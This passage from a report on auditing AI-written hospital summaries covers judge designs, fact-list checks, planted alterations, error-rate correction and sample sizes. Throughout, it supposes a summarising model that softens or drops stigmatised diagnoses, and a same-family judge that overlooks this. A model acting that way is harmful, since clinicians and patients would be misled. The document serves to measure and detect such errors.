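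They tested eight judge designs, which differed in whether the judge was asked only about unsupported statements or also about missing ones, whether it was asked for a yes/no answer or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. Here are four of the eight.

| What the judge was asked | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Omissions detected | False alarms |
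|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, score, eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, score, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Across all eight designs, the paired scores were 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Asking the judge about completeness raised the detection rate mostly because the judge then flagged more notes of every kind. A judge that flags 40% of flawed notes and 32% of perfect ones gives a hospital very little help in telling them apart.

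The researchers attribute the difference between additions and omissions to the fact that a judge can compare an added statement with the transcript, while an omission leaves no text to examine. Changing the prompt had little effect. One judge came from the researchers' own commercial product, and its prompt contained the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting the line slightly lowered detection, from 16.4% to 13.1%, and replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%. The false-alarm rate was 12.1% for all three versions. A hospital that buys a judge should ask to see its prompt, since it may contain instructions to ignore the errors the hospital is worried about.

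These results come mainly from one GPT-family model that answered without reasoning first. A Gemini-family judge also detected added content better than omissions, but one design detected about 20% of omissions with a false alarm rate below 4%. When the original model was allowed to reason, its paired score on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67 on a smaller set of notes. Its score on added and altered content rose too, so the gap didn't close. A newer model may well detect more omissions, but a hospital shouldn't assume that a judge that reliably detects invented content will also reliably detect omissions.

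### What a list of facts adds

Fox and colleagues' fact-list check extracts about 39 facts per note, drops weak or duplicate ones, and grades the rest with the rubric. A judge then marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is absent. The check detected 24.6% of notes with an omission (72 of 293) and wrongly flagged 2.7% of clean notes (3 of 112).

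A cheaper version puts the whole procedure into one prompt, produced by software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that score better. The prompt tells the model to list the transcript's facts first and then look for each one in the note. It worked only when the model was allowed to reason. By majority vote over three runs, it flagged 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. Each call cost about 5 cents, compared with 45 cents a note for the longer procedure. However, it returns only a score, while the longer procedure names the missing fact and its severity, so the clinician knows where to look.

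Both versions did better on critical omissions. The single prompt detected 58.9% of them and the longer procedure detected 39.7%. Both still missed most flawed notes. If 100 of 1,000 notes had an omission, the single prompt would flag about 37 of them, along with 56 sound notes. The longer procedure would flag about 25, along with 24 sound notes.

Most of the benefit comes from asking about each fact separately, which gave a paired score of 0.79 on omissions. When the researchers gave an ordinary judge the list of facts but still asked for one overall score, its paired score on the same pairs rose from 0.57 to 0.63.

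Detection also depends on how the software combines the answers. One missing fact in 38 barely changes an average, so clean notes averaged 95.3% coverage and flawed ones 92.9%. On a smaller set of notes, with the false-alarm rate held at 2.1%, a threshold on the average detected 7.6% of flawed notes, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% from the same answers. A hospital's overall omission rate similarly hides the loss of one kind of diagnosis.

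The rule ignores any fact graded below critical, a weakness that could affect sensitive findings in particular. The rubric's examples of supporting errors include "omitted social context relevant to follow-up". A model that treats drinking or violence at home as social context could grade them as supporting, and the rule would then never flag their omission. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0%, but it also flagged 35.7% of clean notes. A safer option is for the hospital to decide in advance which sensitive findings count as critical.

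Fact lists are also worse at catching additions. The longer procedure's coverage score was only 0.66 on pairs with added or altered content, because an invented statement doesn't remove any facts from the note. The single prompt scored 0.98. A hospital using the longer procedure would also need a judge that checks the summary's own statements.

### When the fact survives elsewhere

Both versions failed on the 57 notes that still stated the deleted fact in full elsewhere. The longer procedure flagged none of them. The single prompt flagged four (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate on clean notes.

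Suppose a faithful discharge summary lists severe alcohol use disorder among the diagnoses and again in the follow-up plan. If a model drops it from the diagnoses, a judge that searches the whole summary will still find it in the plan, but a doctor who reads only the diagnosis list would miss it. In 55 of the 61 pairs of this kind that the researchers built, the surviving statement was under a different heading from the deleted one. A clinician might reasonably say that nothing is missing, since the fact is still in the summary. The harm may often be small, because in 37 of the 61 pairs the fact survived in the assessment or plan, which most readers look at.

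A softened summary could pass in the same way, with worse consequences. If the social history contains "drinks socially" while the plan mentions severe alcohol use disorder, a judge looking for the disorder will mark it as present, even though the two sections contradict each other. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, but they haven't tested this.

### How far to trust these results

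Fox works for Composo, a company that builds commercial evaluation tools, and the researchers designed the longer fact-list procedure themselves. They declare this interest and have released the benchmark, the prompts and the judgements. The physician author who designed the study also did most of the human checking. The physician reviewed ten notes where the procedure and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which answer, and agreed with the procedure every time.

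The procedure could also have had an unfair advantage, because the researchers built the test using the same first step, with the same model listing facts from the transcript. However, a cruder fact-list check that used different prompts and a different model to list the facts achieved a similar paired score, so this advantage probably doesn't explain the whole result.

The thresholds did not carry over to real products. The researchers ran the checks on 261 notes written by three commercial AI scribes. A panel had verified an omission in 87 of them and found no error in the other 174. The longer procedure flagged 51.7% of the notes with omissions and 22.4% of the others, while the single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the panel missed. After the researchers reset the single prompt's threshold for these notes, it flagged 32.2%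 of the notes with omissions and 5.2% of the others. They did not reset the longer procedure's threshold. A hospital therefore can't rely on a published or advertised false-alarm rate and has to measure its own.

### Learning what matters from past summaries

A fact-list check relies on a model to decide which facts are important. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, instead learned importance from what clinicians had written. They took 5,000 internal medicine admissions at one academic medical centre, with 2.9 million sentences of notes. GPT-5-mini compared each sentence with the clinician's hospital-course narrative and gave it one of three labels:

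- 2 if the narrative directly stated the same thing
- 1 if the sentence was related to something in the narrative but differed from it, for example by adding detail
- 0 if nothing in the narrative corresponded to it

A smaller model then learned to predict which sentences would get a 1 or a 2. For a new admission, it picks the 100 highest-ranked sentences, and an LLM judge looks for each one in the AI-written summary and gives it one of the same three labels. The clinician sees only the sentences labelled 0. Checking a summary took under 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents.

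Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked candidates for each of 25 AI summaries, without knowing whether each candidate came from OmitEHR or from a pipeline that asked an LLM to judge importance.

| Omissions per summary confirmed by | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR's advantage is clear, and it is proportionally larger where both clinicians agreed. But each candidate came with an AI-written explanation of what the sentence added to the summary, which may have made omissions seem more important. The study also included no control sentences known to be covered or unimportant, so it cannot show how often the clinicians would have wrongly confirmed an omission. It did not measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed, because that would have required reading the full notes, about 580 sentences per admission.

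Learning from past summaries is particularly risky for sensitive findings. If the hospital's clinicians have usually left HIV or past suicide attempts out of the hospital course, perhaps for privacy or because the patient came in with something else, the model would learn to rank sentences about them low. If the sentence about a suicide attempt falls outside the top 100, the judge never looks for it, so the check would report no omission even if the summary leaves the attempt out.

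This is an inference from how OmitEHR works, and the study has no results by type of diagnosis. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians' summaries may omit important information. A hospital could test for the problem by comparing how the model ranks sentences about sensitive findings with how it ranks sentences about their controls. It could also send every finding on its audit list to the judge, regardless of rank.

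Other measures of importance can have blind spots too. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced MED-OMIT, which lists the facts in a doctor-patient conversation, looks for each one in the AI-written note, and weights a missing fact by how much it changes a simulated list of possible diagnoses. That makes sense for a fact such as chest pain on exertion. But a pneumonia patient's overdose last year would probably get a low weight because it would hardly change the possible causes of his pneumonia, although it affects which drugs are safe to send home with him.

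### Whether a softened finding would be caught

Neither the Fox benchmark nor the OmitEHR review tested softened findings as a separate group. The types of likely error in the Fox benchmark's fact sheets include hardened certainty but not softening. They also include timing and attribution errors, some of which could be softening, but the main scores combine all added and altered content.

The entries in this table are predictions based on each check's rules, not test results. In the source record, the diagnosis is "alcohol use disorder, severe", and the patient drank up to the day of admission.

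| Wording in the summary | Judge that checks the summary's own statements | Fact list, flag if a critical fact is absent | OmitEHR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of alcohol | Passes: no statement to check | Flags | Shows the sentence if it ranks in the top 100 |
| Drinks socially | Probably flags as unsupported | Flags only if the judge marks the disorder absent, not partly present | Could get label 0 or 1, so it may pass |
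| History of alcohol use disorder | May pass | Probably partly present, so passes | Probably label 1, so passes |
| Alcohol use disorder | Passes: the statement is true | Probably partly present, so passes | Probably label 1, so passes |

The last row is the most worrying, because a judge that checks for unsupported content would find none, and one that checks for missing content may count the diagnosis as present. OmitEHR's instructions make the second error likely. Label 2 requires the summary to preserve severity, certainty and timing, while label 1 covers a source sentence that is "broader or narrower" than the summary's claim. A softened finding fits label 1, and the clinician never sees sentences with that label.

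*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) splits an AI-written text into separate facts and checks each one against the patient's record, as in the table's second column. This should be good at catching "drinks socially" but bad at catching "alcohol use disorder" on its own.

The closest evidence comes from the 86 notes in the Fox benchmark that kept a fragment of the deleted fact. The researchers graded a surviving mention as a fragment, their weakest grade, when it kept part of the fact but lost a defining detail, such as a value or a hedge. Losing "severe" is similar. The single prompt flagged 27.9% of the notes with a fragment and 53.3% of those with no trace of the fact. The best of the eight ordinary judges also did worse on fragments, with a paired score of 0.61 compared with 0.69. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different facts, but it suggests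 that a partly preserved finding is harder to catch than a missing one.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more graded measure of coverage. A judge rates how important each source sentence is and whether the summary covers it fully, partly or not at all. The judge does this five times, and the software averages the ratings, counting "partly" as half. The clinician sees sentences that meet two thresholds, one for importance and one for lack of coverage. A softened finding rated "partly" every time would score 0.5 for lack of coverage, so the clinician would see it only if that threshold were 0.5 or lower.

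The software uses labelled examples to set the thresholds so that, on average, the share of true omissions not shown to clinicians stays within a chosen limit, which was 15% in the main experiments. In tests on five kinds of summary, CARE found 89 to 92% of omissions, but it showed a lot of text to do so. For hospital-course summaries, a clinician would have to look at 62% of the source sentences, or about 71 per patient.

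CARE's guarantee has two limits for sensitive findings. The labels that set its thresholds allow only "covered" or "not covered" and accept paraphrase, so a softened finding labelled "covered" would not count as an omission. The guarantee also applies only to the average over all documents, not to any subgroup. CARE found 89.5% of omissions in the hospital-course summaries, but if one in ten of those omissions were sensitive, it could have missed half of the sensitive ones and only 6% of the others.

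A hospital could adapt these checks by also showing clinicians the partly covered sentences. In the OmitEHR review, the judge labelled 628 sentences as partly covered and 624 as absent, so clinicians would see about 50 sentences per summary instead of 25. Many of these omissions would be harmless, because a good summary leaves out detail. The distinction between full, partial and absent coverage may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues originally based part of their procedure on it, but the pattern they had found did not hold up on new notes.

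A more promising change, though untested, is to split each finding into its properties before the judge sees it. For "alcohol use disorder, severe, drinking up to admission", the judge would answer four separate questions: whether the summary states that the patient has alcohol use disorder, that it is severe, that it is current, and that a clinician diagnosed it. A missing "severe" would then be a complete absence, which fact-list checks detect more often than a partial one. The questions also match the properties on the grading scale, so the answers would show how a finding had changed. This approach applies the most useful result in the Fox study, that judges do better with narrow questions.

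### When the judge resembles the summariser

If a hospital uses the same model, or two models from one company, to write and check summaries, the judge may overlook softening for the same reason the summariser produced it. For example, a model that drops "severe" as an unnecessary detail when summarising may also accept a summary without the word as a fair paraphrase when judging.

In the OmitEHR review, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the 25 summaries and decided which source sentences they covered. The clinicians saw only the sentences the model marked as not covered, so they could not catch any it had wrongly marked as covered.

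Bedi and colleagues raise a related concern about their own study. GPT-5 labelled the examples that set CARE's thresholds, and the smaller GPT-5-mini acted as the judge, so the two could make the same mistakes. The researchers simulated this for hallucinations by adding labelling errors that matched the judge's. On one set of discharge summaries, the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination rose to 27%, above the 15% target. The simulation shows that errors shared by the judge and the labels can matter a lot, but it did not test errors shared by the judge and the summariser.

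They also replaced the original summariser, a Llama model, with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The error rates stayed within the target for all three, even when the summariser and the judge came from the same family. This is mildly reassuring, but GPT-5 had also supplied the answer key, so the test would not have revealed errors that all GPT models miss.

The Fox benchmark offers some evidence that using a second model family adds information. When models from two families checked 126 attempts to delete a fact completely, they disagreed on at least one question for 36 of the attempts. Across all the attempted omissions, they disagreed most often about whether the fact was gone, with one model counting a surviving fragment as the fact and the other not. A judge has to make the same kind of decision about a softened finding. But models from the same family sometimes disagree too. In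 the test of severity without a rubric, one generation graded 52 details as supporting, and another generation of the same family graded 37 of those as critical.

Software can also check facts without a language model. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Healthcare LLMs with Granular Fact-Checking and Domain-Specific Adaptation*, Zeba, Al Mamun and colleagues (2025) split 104 summaries into 3,786 statements and compared them with patients' records using rules for negation, dates and numbers, along with a measure of text similarity. Precision was 0.89 and recall was 0.82. Such a check is less likely to share a language model's tendencies, but it tests only what the summary contains, so it would accept "alcohol use disorder" without "severe".

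Shared habits would be most harmful if they affected sensitive findings more than controls. Suppose a summariser softens 20 of 100 sensitive findings and 10 of 100 control findings. A judge that detects 40% of the softened sensitive findings and 80% of the softened controls would report eight of each, so the results would not show that the summariser softens sensitive findings twice as often. A hospital can check for this by giving the same planted softenings to judges from two model families, including the summariser's own, and comparing their detection rates for sensitive and control findings.

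## Measuring the audit's own miss rate and setting the sample size

If an audit finds three softened diagnoses in 500 summaries, the model may be faithful, or the audit may have missed most of the changes. Published error rates vary enough with the reviewer and the criteria to make the second possibility realistic. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. They also cite a test by Vachhani and colleagues, who ran one hallucination judge on the same 100 notes under two sets of criteria and got rates of 35.2% and 9.1%.

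A strict audit can reject most of the possible errors it first flags. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used software to check 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, and it flagged 13,678 possible errors. An importance filter kept 5,898 of them, and 618 remained after review by two models told to refute as many as they could. They conclude that a failure rate depends as much on the method used to measure it as on the scribes.

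A check can also miss every defect. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a company's software agent that takes food and drink orders. The agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The gate reacted only to crashes and broken fixed rules and ignored the LLM judge's quality scores. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs for 125 of them, but none of those notes triggered the gate. A hospital could make the same mistake with a dashboard that counts only the summaries an LLM judge fails outright.

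### Planting alterations

An auditor can measure the miss rate with planted alterations, in six steps:

1. Take summaries that a clinician has already checked against the source record, finding by finding.
2. In a copy of each, soften or remove one finding. Use sensitive findings for half of the copies and control findings for the other half.
3. In some further copies, reword a finding without changing its meaning.
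4. Have a second clinician compare every edit with the source record, and discard any edit that the two clinicians disagree about.
5. Mix the copies, unmarked, with ordinary summaries and run the audit as usual.
6. Calculate the detection rate separately for each category.

The edits have to match across categories. If the auditor changes "alcohol use disorder, severe" to "alcohol use disorder", she should also change "chronic obstructive lung disease, severe" to "chronic obstructive lung disease". If she instead deletes the lung disease, the audit may catch more of the control edits only because they are larger. She also has to change every mention of the finding, which is difficult, as Fox and colleagues' failed removals showed.

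A judge may flag an edited sentence only because it reads slightly unlike the text around it, which would look like detecting softening. The harmless rewordings in step 3 guard against this error. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) used a similar control. It planted unsupported diagnoses in source records and paired each altered record with a matched version containing only a rephrasing. A clinician then reviewed 24 pairs of summaries without knowing which summary came from the altered record. In one pair, the clinician judged that the control summary already mentioned the condition, so the planted diagnosis had not caused the mention.

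The second clinician matters because people disagree about whether an edit does any harm. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), three models planted 13 types of error in answers to health questions, and 12 clinical reviewers judged 117 of the resulting pairs, two reviewers to a pair. The two reviewers agreed on whether the error would change diagnosis or management in 69% of the pairs. Without four of the error types, including overconfidence and made-up evidence, agreement rose to 84%. Edits that only change how certain a diagnosis sounds will probably cause similar disagreement in a hospital. The second clinician should therefore use the grading scale to confirm that the edit softens the finding by the intended amount, instead of giving a general opinion about harm.

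A flag should count as a catch only if it points to the planted change. If the planted change is the deletion of "severe", a reviewer who flags the summary for a wrong discharge date has not caught it. Software can also flag a note for the wrong reason. When Fox and colleagues ran their fact-list check on real scribe notes with verified omissions, the facts it named did not include the verified omission in a quarter of the notes it flagged.

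Planted texts must stay out of the live record, where a doctor could act on one or a later summary could use it as a source. Labels can't prevent this, because reviewers must not be able to recognise the planted texts. The auditor therefore needs a separate system that cannot write to patients' records. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* recommends an isolated environment for testing AI tools that handle patients' messages, for similar reasons. One person outside the review should keep the list of alterations.

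About 100 planted alterations per category is a reasonable minimum. If the audit catches 25 of 100, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate is about 18% to 34%. That is wide, but 100 per category would usually be enough to detect a difference if the audit catches 25% of softened controls and only 10% of softened sensitive findings.

### How many errors doctors catch

Human reviewers need to be tested with planted errors, just as software does. In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians who reviewed the drafts caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors. LLM judges, by contrast, detect added or altered statements much better than omissions. Reviewing a short message is a different task from reviewing a hospital summary, so the comparison is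 loose, but the physicians' results are a good reason not to treat a clinician's review as ground truth.

Other studies found higher detection rates in easier conditions. Bedi and colleagues reported that clinicians who had the source document found 50.4% of omissions, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper bound. In a study by Shen and colleagues, twelve radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words, averaging 62%. The radiologists could detect those omissions from the report alone, whereas "severe alcohol use disorder" still reads normally after "severe" is dropped.

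Trust in the software probably lowers the rate at which reviewers catch errors. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82% to 46%.

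The review points out that these figures may not carry over to practice because the product was simulated. But a doctor who has signed fifty accurate drafts may read the next one in a similar frame of mind. An audit reviewer who knows that some summaries contain planted errors is likely to be more suspicious. Her detection rate therefore applies to the audit and probably overstates the share of errors doctors catch when they sign drafts. Keeping planted copies to a small share of the sample reduces this problem.

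### Correcting the flagged rate

The flags in an audit come from altered items that it detects and sound items that it flags by mistake. With both rates measured, the auditor can work back to an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for LLM judges and notes that the estimator assumes the judge is better than random guessing, meaning its detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate.

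Suppose a fact-list check flags 4% of a hospital's summaries, and its detection and false-alarm rates are the 24.6% and 2.7% that Fox and colleagues measured on their benchmark:

(4 − 2.7) / (24.6 − 2.7) = 1.3 / 21.9 = 5.9%

In 1,000 summaries, the check would flag 40, of which about 15 would be correct and 25 would be false alarms. It would miss about 45 altered summaries. If the check detects only 10% of softened sensitive findings, the same 4% flag rate implies a true rate of 1.3 / 7.3, or about 18%.

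The planted alterations have to resemble the errors the hospital is worried about, because the check catches some kinds more often than others. On a subset of Fox and colleagues' notes, the fact-list check flagged 21 of the 62 notes that had lost every trace of a fact (34%), but only 6 of the 36 that kept a fragment (17%). It also flagged 1 of 47 clean notes (2.1%). Suppose the check flags 4% of a hospital's notes. If the hospital had planted only complete removals, it would use the 34% detection rate and, after correcting for false positives, estimate that 6% of its notes were altered. The 17% rate is probably closer to the detection rate for softened findings, and using it would raise the estimate to 13%.

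The share of altered items in the test set doesn't have to match real life. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the correction still works when that share differs, provided the judge's verdict depends only on whether an item is sound or altered. An auditor can therefore plant hundreds of alterations even if real ones are rare.

Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in all three rates, and it can be wide. With 40 flags in 1,000 summaries, the detection rate from Fox and colleagues' 293 notes with omissions, and the false-alarm rate from their 112 clean notes, the estimate is about 6%, but the 95% interval runs from 0 to nearly 20%. More than four-fifths of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which is based on three false alarms. Finding about the same rate in 1,000 clean notes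 (27 false alarms) would lower the upper limit to about 14%.

When the check is weak, an auditor should put most of her effort into confirming sound items rather than planting alterations. In this example, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a ratio of about six sound items to every altered one. They suggest starting with a small pilot, for instance ten of each, and using the results to divide the remaining work.

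When the check flags fewer summaries than its false-alarm rate alone would predict, the corrected estimate is negative. For example, a flagged rate of 2% would give a true rate of −3%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a classifier that looks for similar comments in reviews of scientific papers, sets such results to zero. That zero doesn't show that the model made no errors. Zhang and colleagues warn that the formula cannot recover the true rate from a gate that flags nothing.

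### When detection differs between categories

Selective softening is a difference between two rates, so the auditor has to correct each rate with its own detection rate. The next table uses invented numbers to show what can happen if she corrects both with the average detection rate, 27.5%. The false-alarm rate is 2.7% throughout.

| Case | Findings | True rate of softening | Actual detection rate | Flagged | Estimate with the shared rate |
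|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sensitive | 8% | 15% | 3.7% | 4% |
| 1 | Control | 4% | 40% | 4.2% | 6% |
| 2 | Sensitive | 6% | 40% | 4.9% | 9% |
| 2 | Control | 6% | 15% | 3.4% | 3% |

In case 1, the model softens sensitive findings twice as often as control findings, but the audit shows a lower rate for sensitive findings. In case 2, the model softens both equally often, but the audit shows a threefold difference. Correcting each of the four rows with its own detection rate gives the true figures.

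Unequal false-alarm rates can also make a model appear to soften sensitive findings more often than controls when it doesn't. A judge might mistake respectful rewording for softening, for example when a summary replaces "alcoholic" with "person with alcohol use disorder". Suppose this raises the judge's false-alarm rate to 5% for sensitive findings, while the rate for controls stays at 2.7%. If the model softens 6% of both kinds of finding and the judge detects a quarter of those cases, a correction that assumes a 2.7% false-alarm rate for both would estimate that the model softens 6% of controls and nearly 16% of sensitive findings. The harmless rewordings among the planted copies would reveal the difference in false-alarm rates.

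Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. He compared two language models' answers to biology questions, using other models as judges, and measured how far each judge's detection rate exceeded its false-alarm rate. One judge's gap was 0.38 on one model's answers and only 0.09 on the other's. A correction that used the same rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference in accuracy when the true difference was positive. In simulations, sharing the rates could make the comparison worse than using the judge's raw output.

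The danger is greatest when the detection rate is barely above the false-alarm rate, because the formula divides by the difference between them, and dividing by a small number magnifies any error. For the fact-list check in the example above, the difference is 0.22, so an error of one percentage point in the false-alarm rate moves the estimate by about four points.

Fiedler advises measuring the gap for each group and comparing the two. If the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero, the groups should not share rates. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since the planted sample may be too small to show the difference. Separate rates take more clinician time and give wider intervals, but they are hard to avoid when the audit's main purpose is to compare categories.

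### How many findings to check

The sample has to be large enough to show a difference that would matter. Suppose the hospital wants to be able to tell a softening rate of 3% for controls from 6% for sensitive findings. By convention, it accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist and wants an 80% chance of finding one that does, which statisticians call 80% power. The usual formula for the number of findings in each group is:

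n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.06, the required sample size is about 745 per group if reviewers catch every case. If they catch only a quarter, the observed rates fall to 0.75% and 1.5%, and the required sample size rises to about 3,100 per group, even with no false alarms.

| Share of cases caught | 3% against 6% | 3% against 9% | 3% against 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
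| All | 745 | 240 | 130 |
| Half | 1,530 | 500 | 280 |
| A quarter | 3,100 | 1,030 | 570 |

False alarms greatly increase the required sample size. With a false-alarm rate of 2.7% and detection of 25% in both groups, the flagged rates would be 3.4% and 4.0%, and the hospital would need about 12,500 findings per group. A clinician who checks each flag against the source record can remove most of the false alarms, bringing that number back towards 3,100. Raising the detection rate reduces the sample size more than any other change in the table. It may be cheaper to have reviewers check 1,530 findings slowly enough to catch half of the silent changes than to have them check 3,100 quickly.

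If one summary in ten contains a sensitive finding, a simple random sample must include about 7,450 summaries to yield the 745 needed. Junior physicians took a median of 11 minutes to score a summary with PDSQI-9, so scoring that many at the same pace would take nearly 1,400 hours. Real audits are far smaller. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes during a two-month pilot and evaluated 356 of them. If one in ten of those 356 contained a sensitive finding, the physicians evaluated about 36 such notes.

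The audit can instead sample by category. The hospital searches its source records for possible sensitive findings, using diagnosis codes and a broad list of keywords, and a clinician confirms the matches. The auditor then draws 745 of the confirmed records at random. If each record also contains a suitable control finding, their 745 summaries supply both the sensitive and the control findings, and the review takes about 140 hours. Searching the summaries instead of the source records would miss every patient whose HIV or alcohol diagnosis the model had dropped.

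A sample chosen this way overrepresents sensitive findings, so the auditor can't report its plain average as the hospital's error rate. To estimate that rate, she has to weight the error rates for sensitive and other findings by how common each kind is in the hospital's records.

Several findings from one summary also provide less information than the same number from different summaries, since a model that shortens one psychiatric diagnosis may shorten the next in the same text. With three sensitive findings per summary and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, the required sample rises by 20%, from 745 to about 890 findings. Fox and colleagues account for this correlation by resampling whole consultations instead of single notes.

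Most hospitals have too few patients with rare diagnoses to reach the required sample size. If one patient in 200 has HIV, a hospital would need about 149,000 discharges to collect 745 HIV findings. It can pool HIV with other sensitive diagnoses, though this may hide a problem that affects only one of them, or share results with other hospitals that use the same tool. It can also accept detecting only large differences. With 100 findings per group and perfect detection, it could reliably distinguish a rate of 3% only from rates of about 14% or more.

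### What zero cases can rule out

If an audit finds no softening in 100 summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, the chance of seeing no cases in 100 would be 0.97^100, or about 5%. When an audit finds no cases, dividing three by the number of summaries checked approximates this upper limit. Zhang and colleagues give 3.7% for the same count because they used a different type of interval.

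That limit assumes perfect detection. If reviewers catch a quarter of cases, the upper limit is about 12%. The limit also applies to the 100 summaries as a whole. If only ten of them contain a sensitive finding, zero cases is consistent with a true rate of up to 26% among such findings, assuming perfect detection. If reviewers catch a quarter of cases, it is consistent with any rate, because they would have a 6% chance of noticing none even if the model had softened all ten.

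## Telling systematic softening from random error

An auditor who has measured the audit's miss rate can estimate how many findings a model altered. To show a pattern in those alterations, the auditor can check whether more of them soften findings than strengthen them, whether this imbalance is larger for sensitive findings than for controls, and whether replacing a sensitive diagnosis with a control diagnosis changes how the model reports the finding. The replacement test gives the strongest evidence because it is the only one that can show that the diagnosis itself causes the difference.

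### Which way the changes lean

Suppose reviewers find 40 sensitive findings whose severity the model changed, and they grade 31 as softened and 9 as hardened. If each change were equally likely to go either way, as in 40 coin tosses, a split at least as lopsided as 31 to 9, in either direction, would occur about 7 times in 10,000. A model with no bias toward softening or hardening is therefore very unlikely to produce such a split.

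The result is at most evidence of general softening. Dropping qualifiers such as "severe" is an easy way to make a summary shorter than its source. A model that did this to every diagnosis, including heart disease, could easily produce 31 and 9 among the sensitive findings.

The coin-toss comparison also assumes that each finding could be hardened as easily as softened. Under the grading scale, a model that deletes every severity word would soften "severe" findings and harden "mild" ones. If 31 of the 40 changed findings were originally severe and 9 were mild, this model would produce 31 softenings and 9 hardenings. The auditor should therefore list each finding's original severity before interpreting the split.

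An even split is some evidence against systematic softening, but it doesn't rule it out. With 20 findings softened and 20 hardened, the true share of softened changes could still be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. The count also excludes omissions, because an omitted finding has no severity to grade.

### Comparing sensitive findings with controls

If the same audit finds 40 control findings with a changed severity, 24 of them softened, the softened share is 60%, compared with 78% for sensitive findings. The usual test for a difference between two proportions gives p ≈ 0.09, and Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious with small counts, gives about 0.15. Neither is below the conventional 0.05, so the audit has not established selective softening. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −2 to 37 percentage points, a range that includes no difference and a very large one.

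The auditor has to test directly whether the lean differs between sensitive findings and controls. Testing each group separately isn't enough. The lean among sensitive findings is significant (p ≈ 0.0007) and the lean among controls, 24 to 16, is not (p ≈ 0.27), but this doesn't show that the two groups differ, because a real lean among controls could easily miss significance in a sample this small.

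A larger sample could show whether sensitive findings are softened more often than controls. By the sample-size formula used earlier, an audit would need about 106 changed findings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 78% and 60%. If it collected 120 in each group and the proportions held, 93 sensitive findings and 72 controls would be softened, and p would fall to about 0.003. If 87 controls were softened instead, the interval for the difference would run from about −6 to 16 percentage points, so the hospital could rule out a large difference but not a small one.

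These percentages describe only the findings that the model changed, so they hide how many it left alone. Here are the same 31 and 24 softened findings with two different numbers of findings checked:

| Findings checked | Sensitive softened | Control softened | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 sensitive, 400 control | 7.8% | 6.0% | 0.33 |
| 200 sensitive, 400 control | 15.5% | 6.0% | 0.0001 |

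In the second row, the model softens sensitive findings more than twice as often as controls and hardens both about equally often (4.5% and 4%). This is clear selective softening, yet the softened share of changes is the same as before, at 31 out of 40 for sensitive findings and 24 out of 40 for controls. The main comparison should therefore be the rate per finding checked, with omissions included. Reporting softened and hardened changes separately is also useful because it distinguishes a model that selectively softens sensitive findings from one that makes errors on them in both directions.

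Even a very small p-value can be misleading if the sensitive findings and controls differ in something besides sensitivity. Suppose a model softens 10% of findings mentioned once in the record and 2% of findings mentioned several times, regardless of diagnosis. If 80% of the sensitive findings but only 30% of the controls are mentioned once, the model will soften 8.4% of sensitive findings and 4.4% of controls. The audit will show nearly a twofold difference even though the softening doesn't depend on stigma. The difference disappears when the two groups are compared separately for findings mentioned once and findings mentioned several times.

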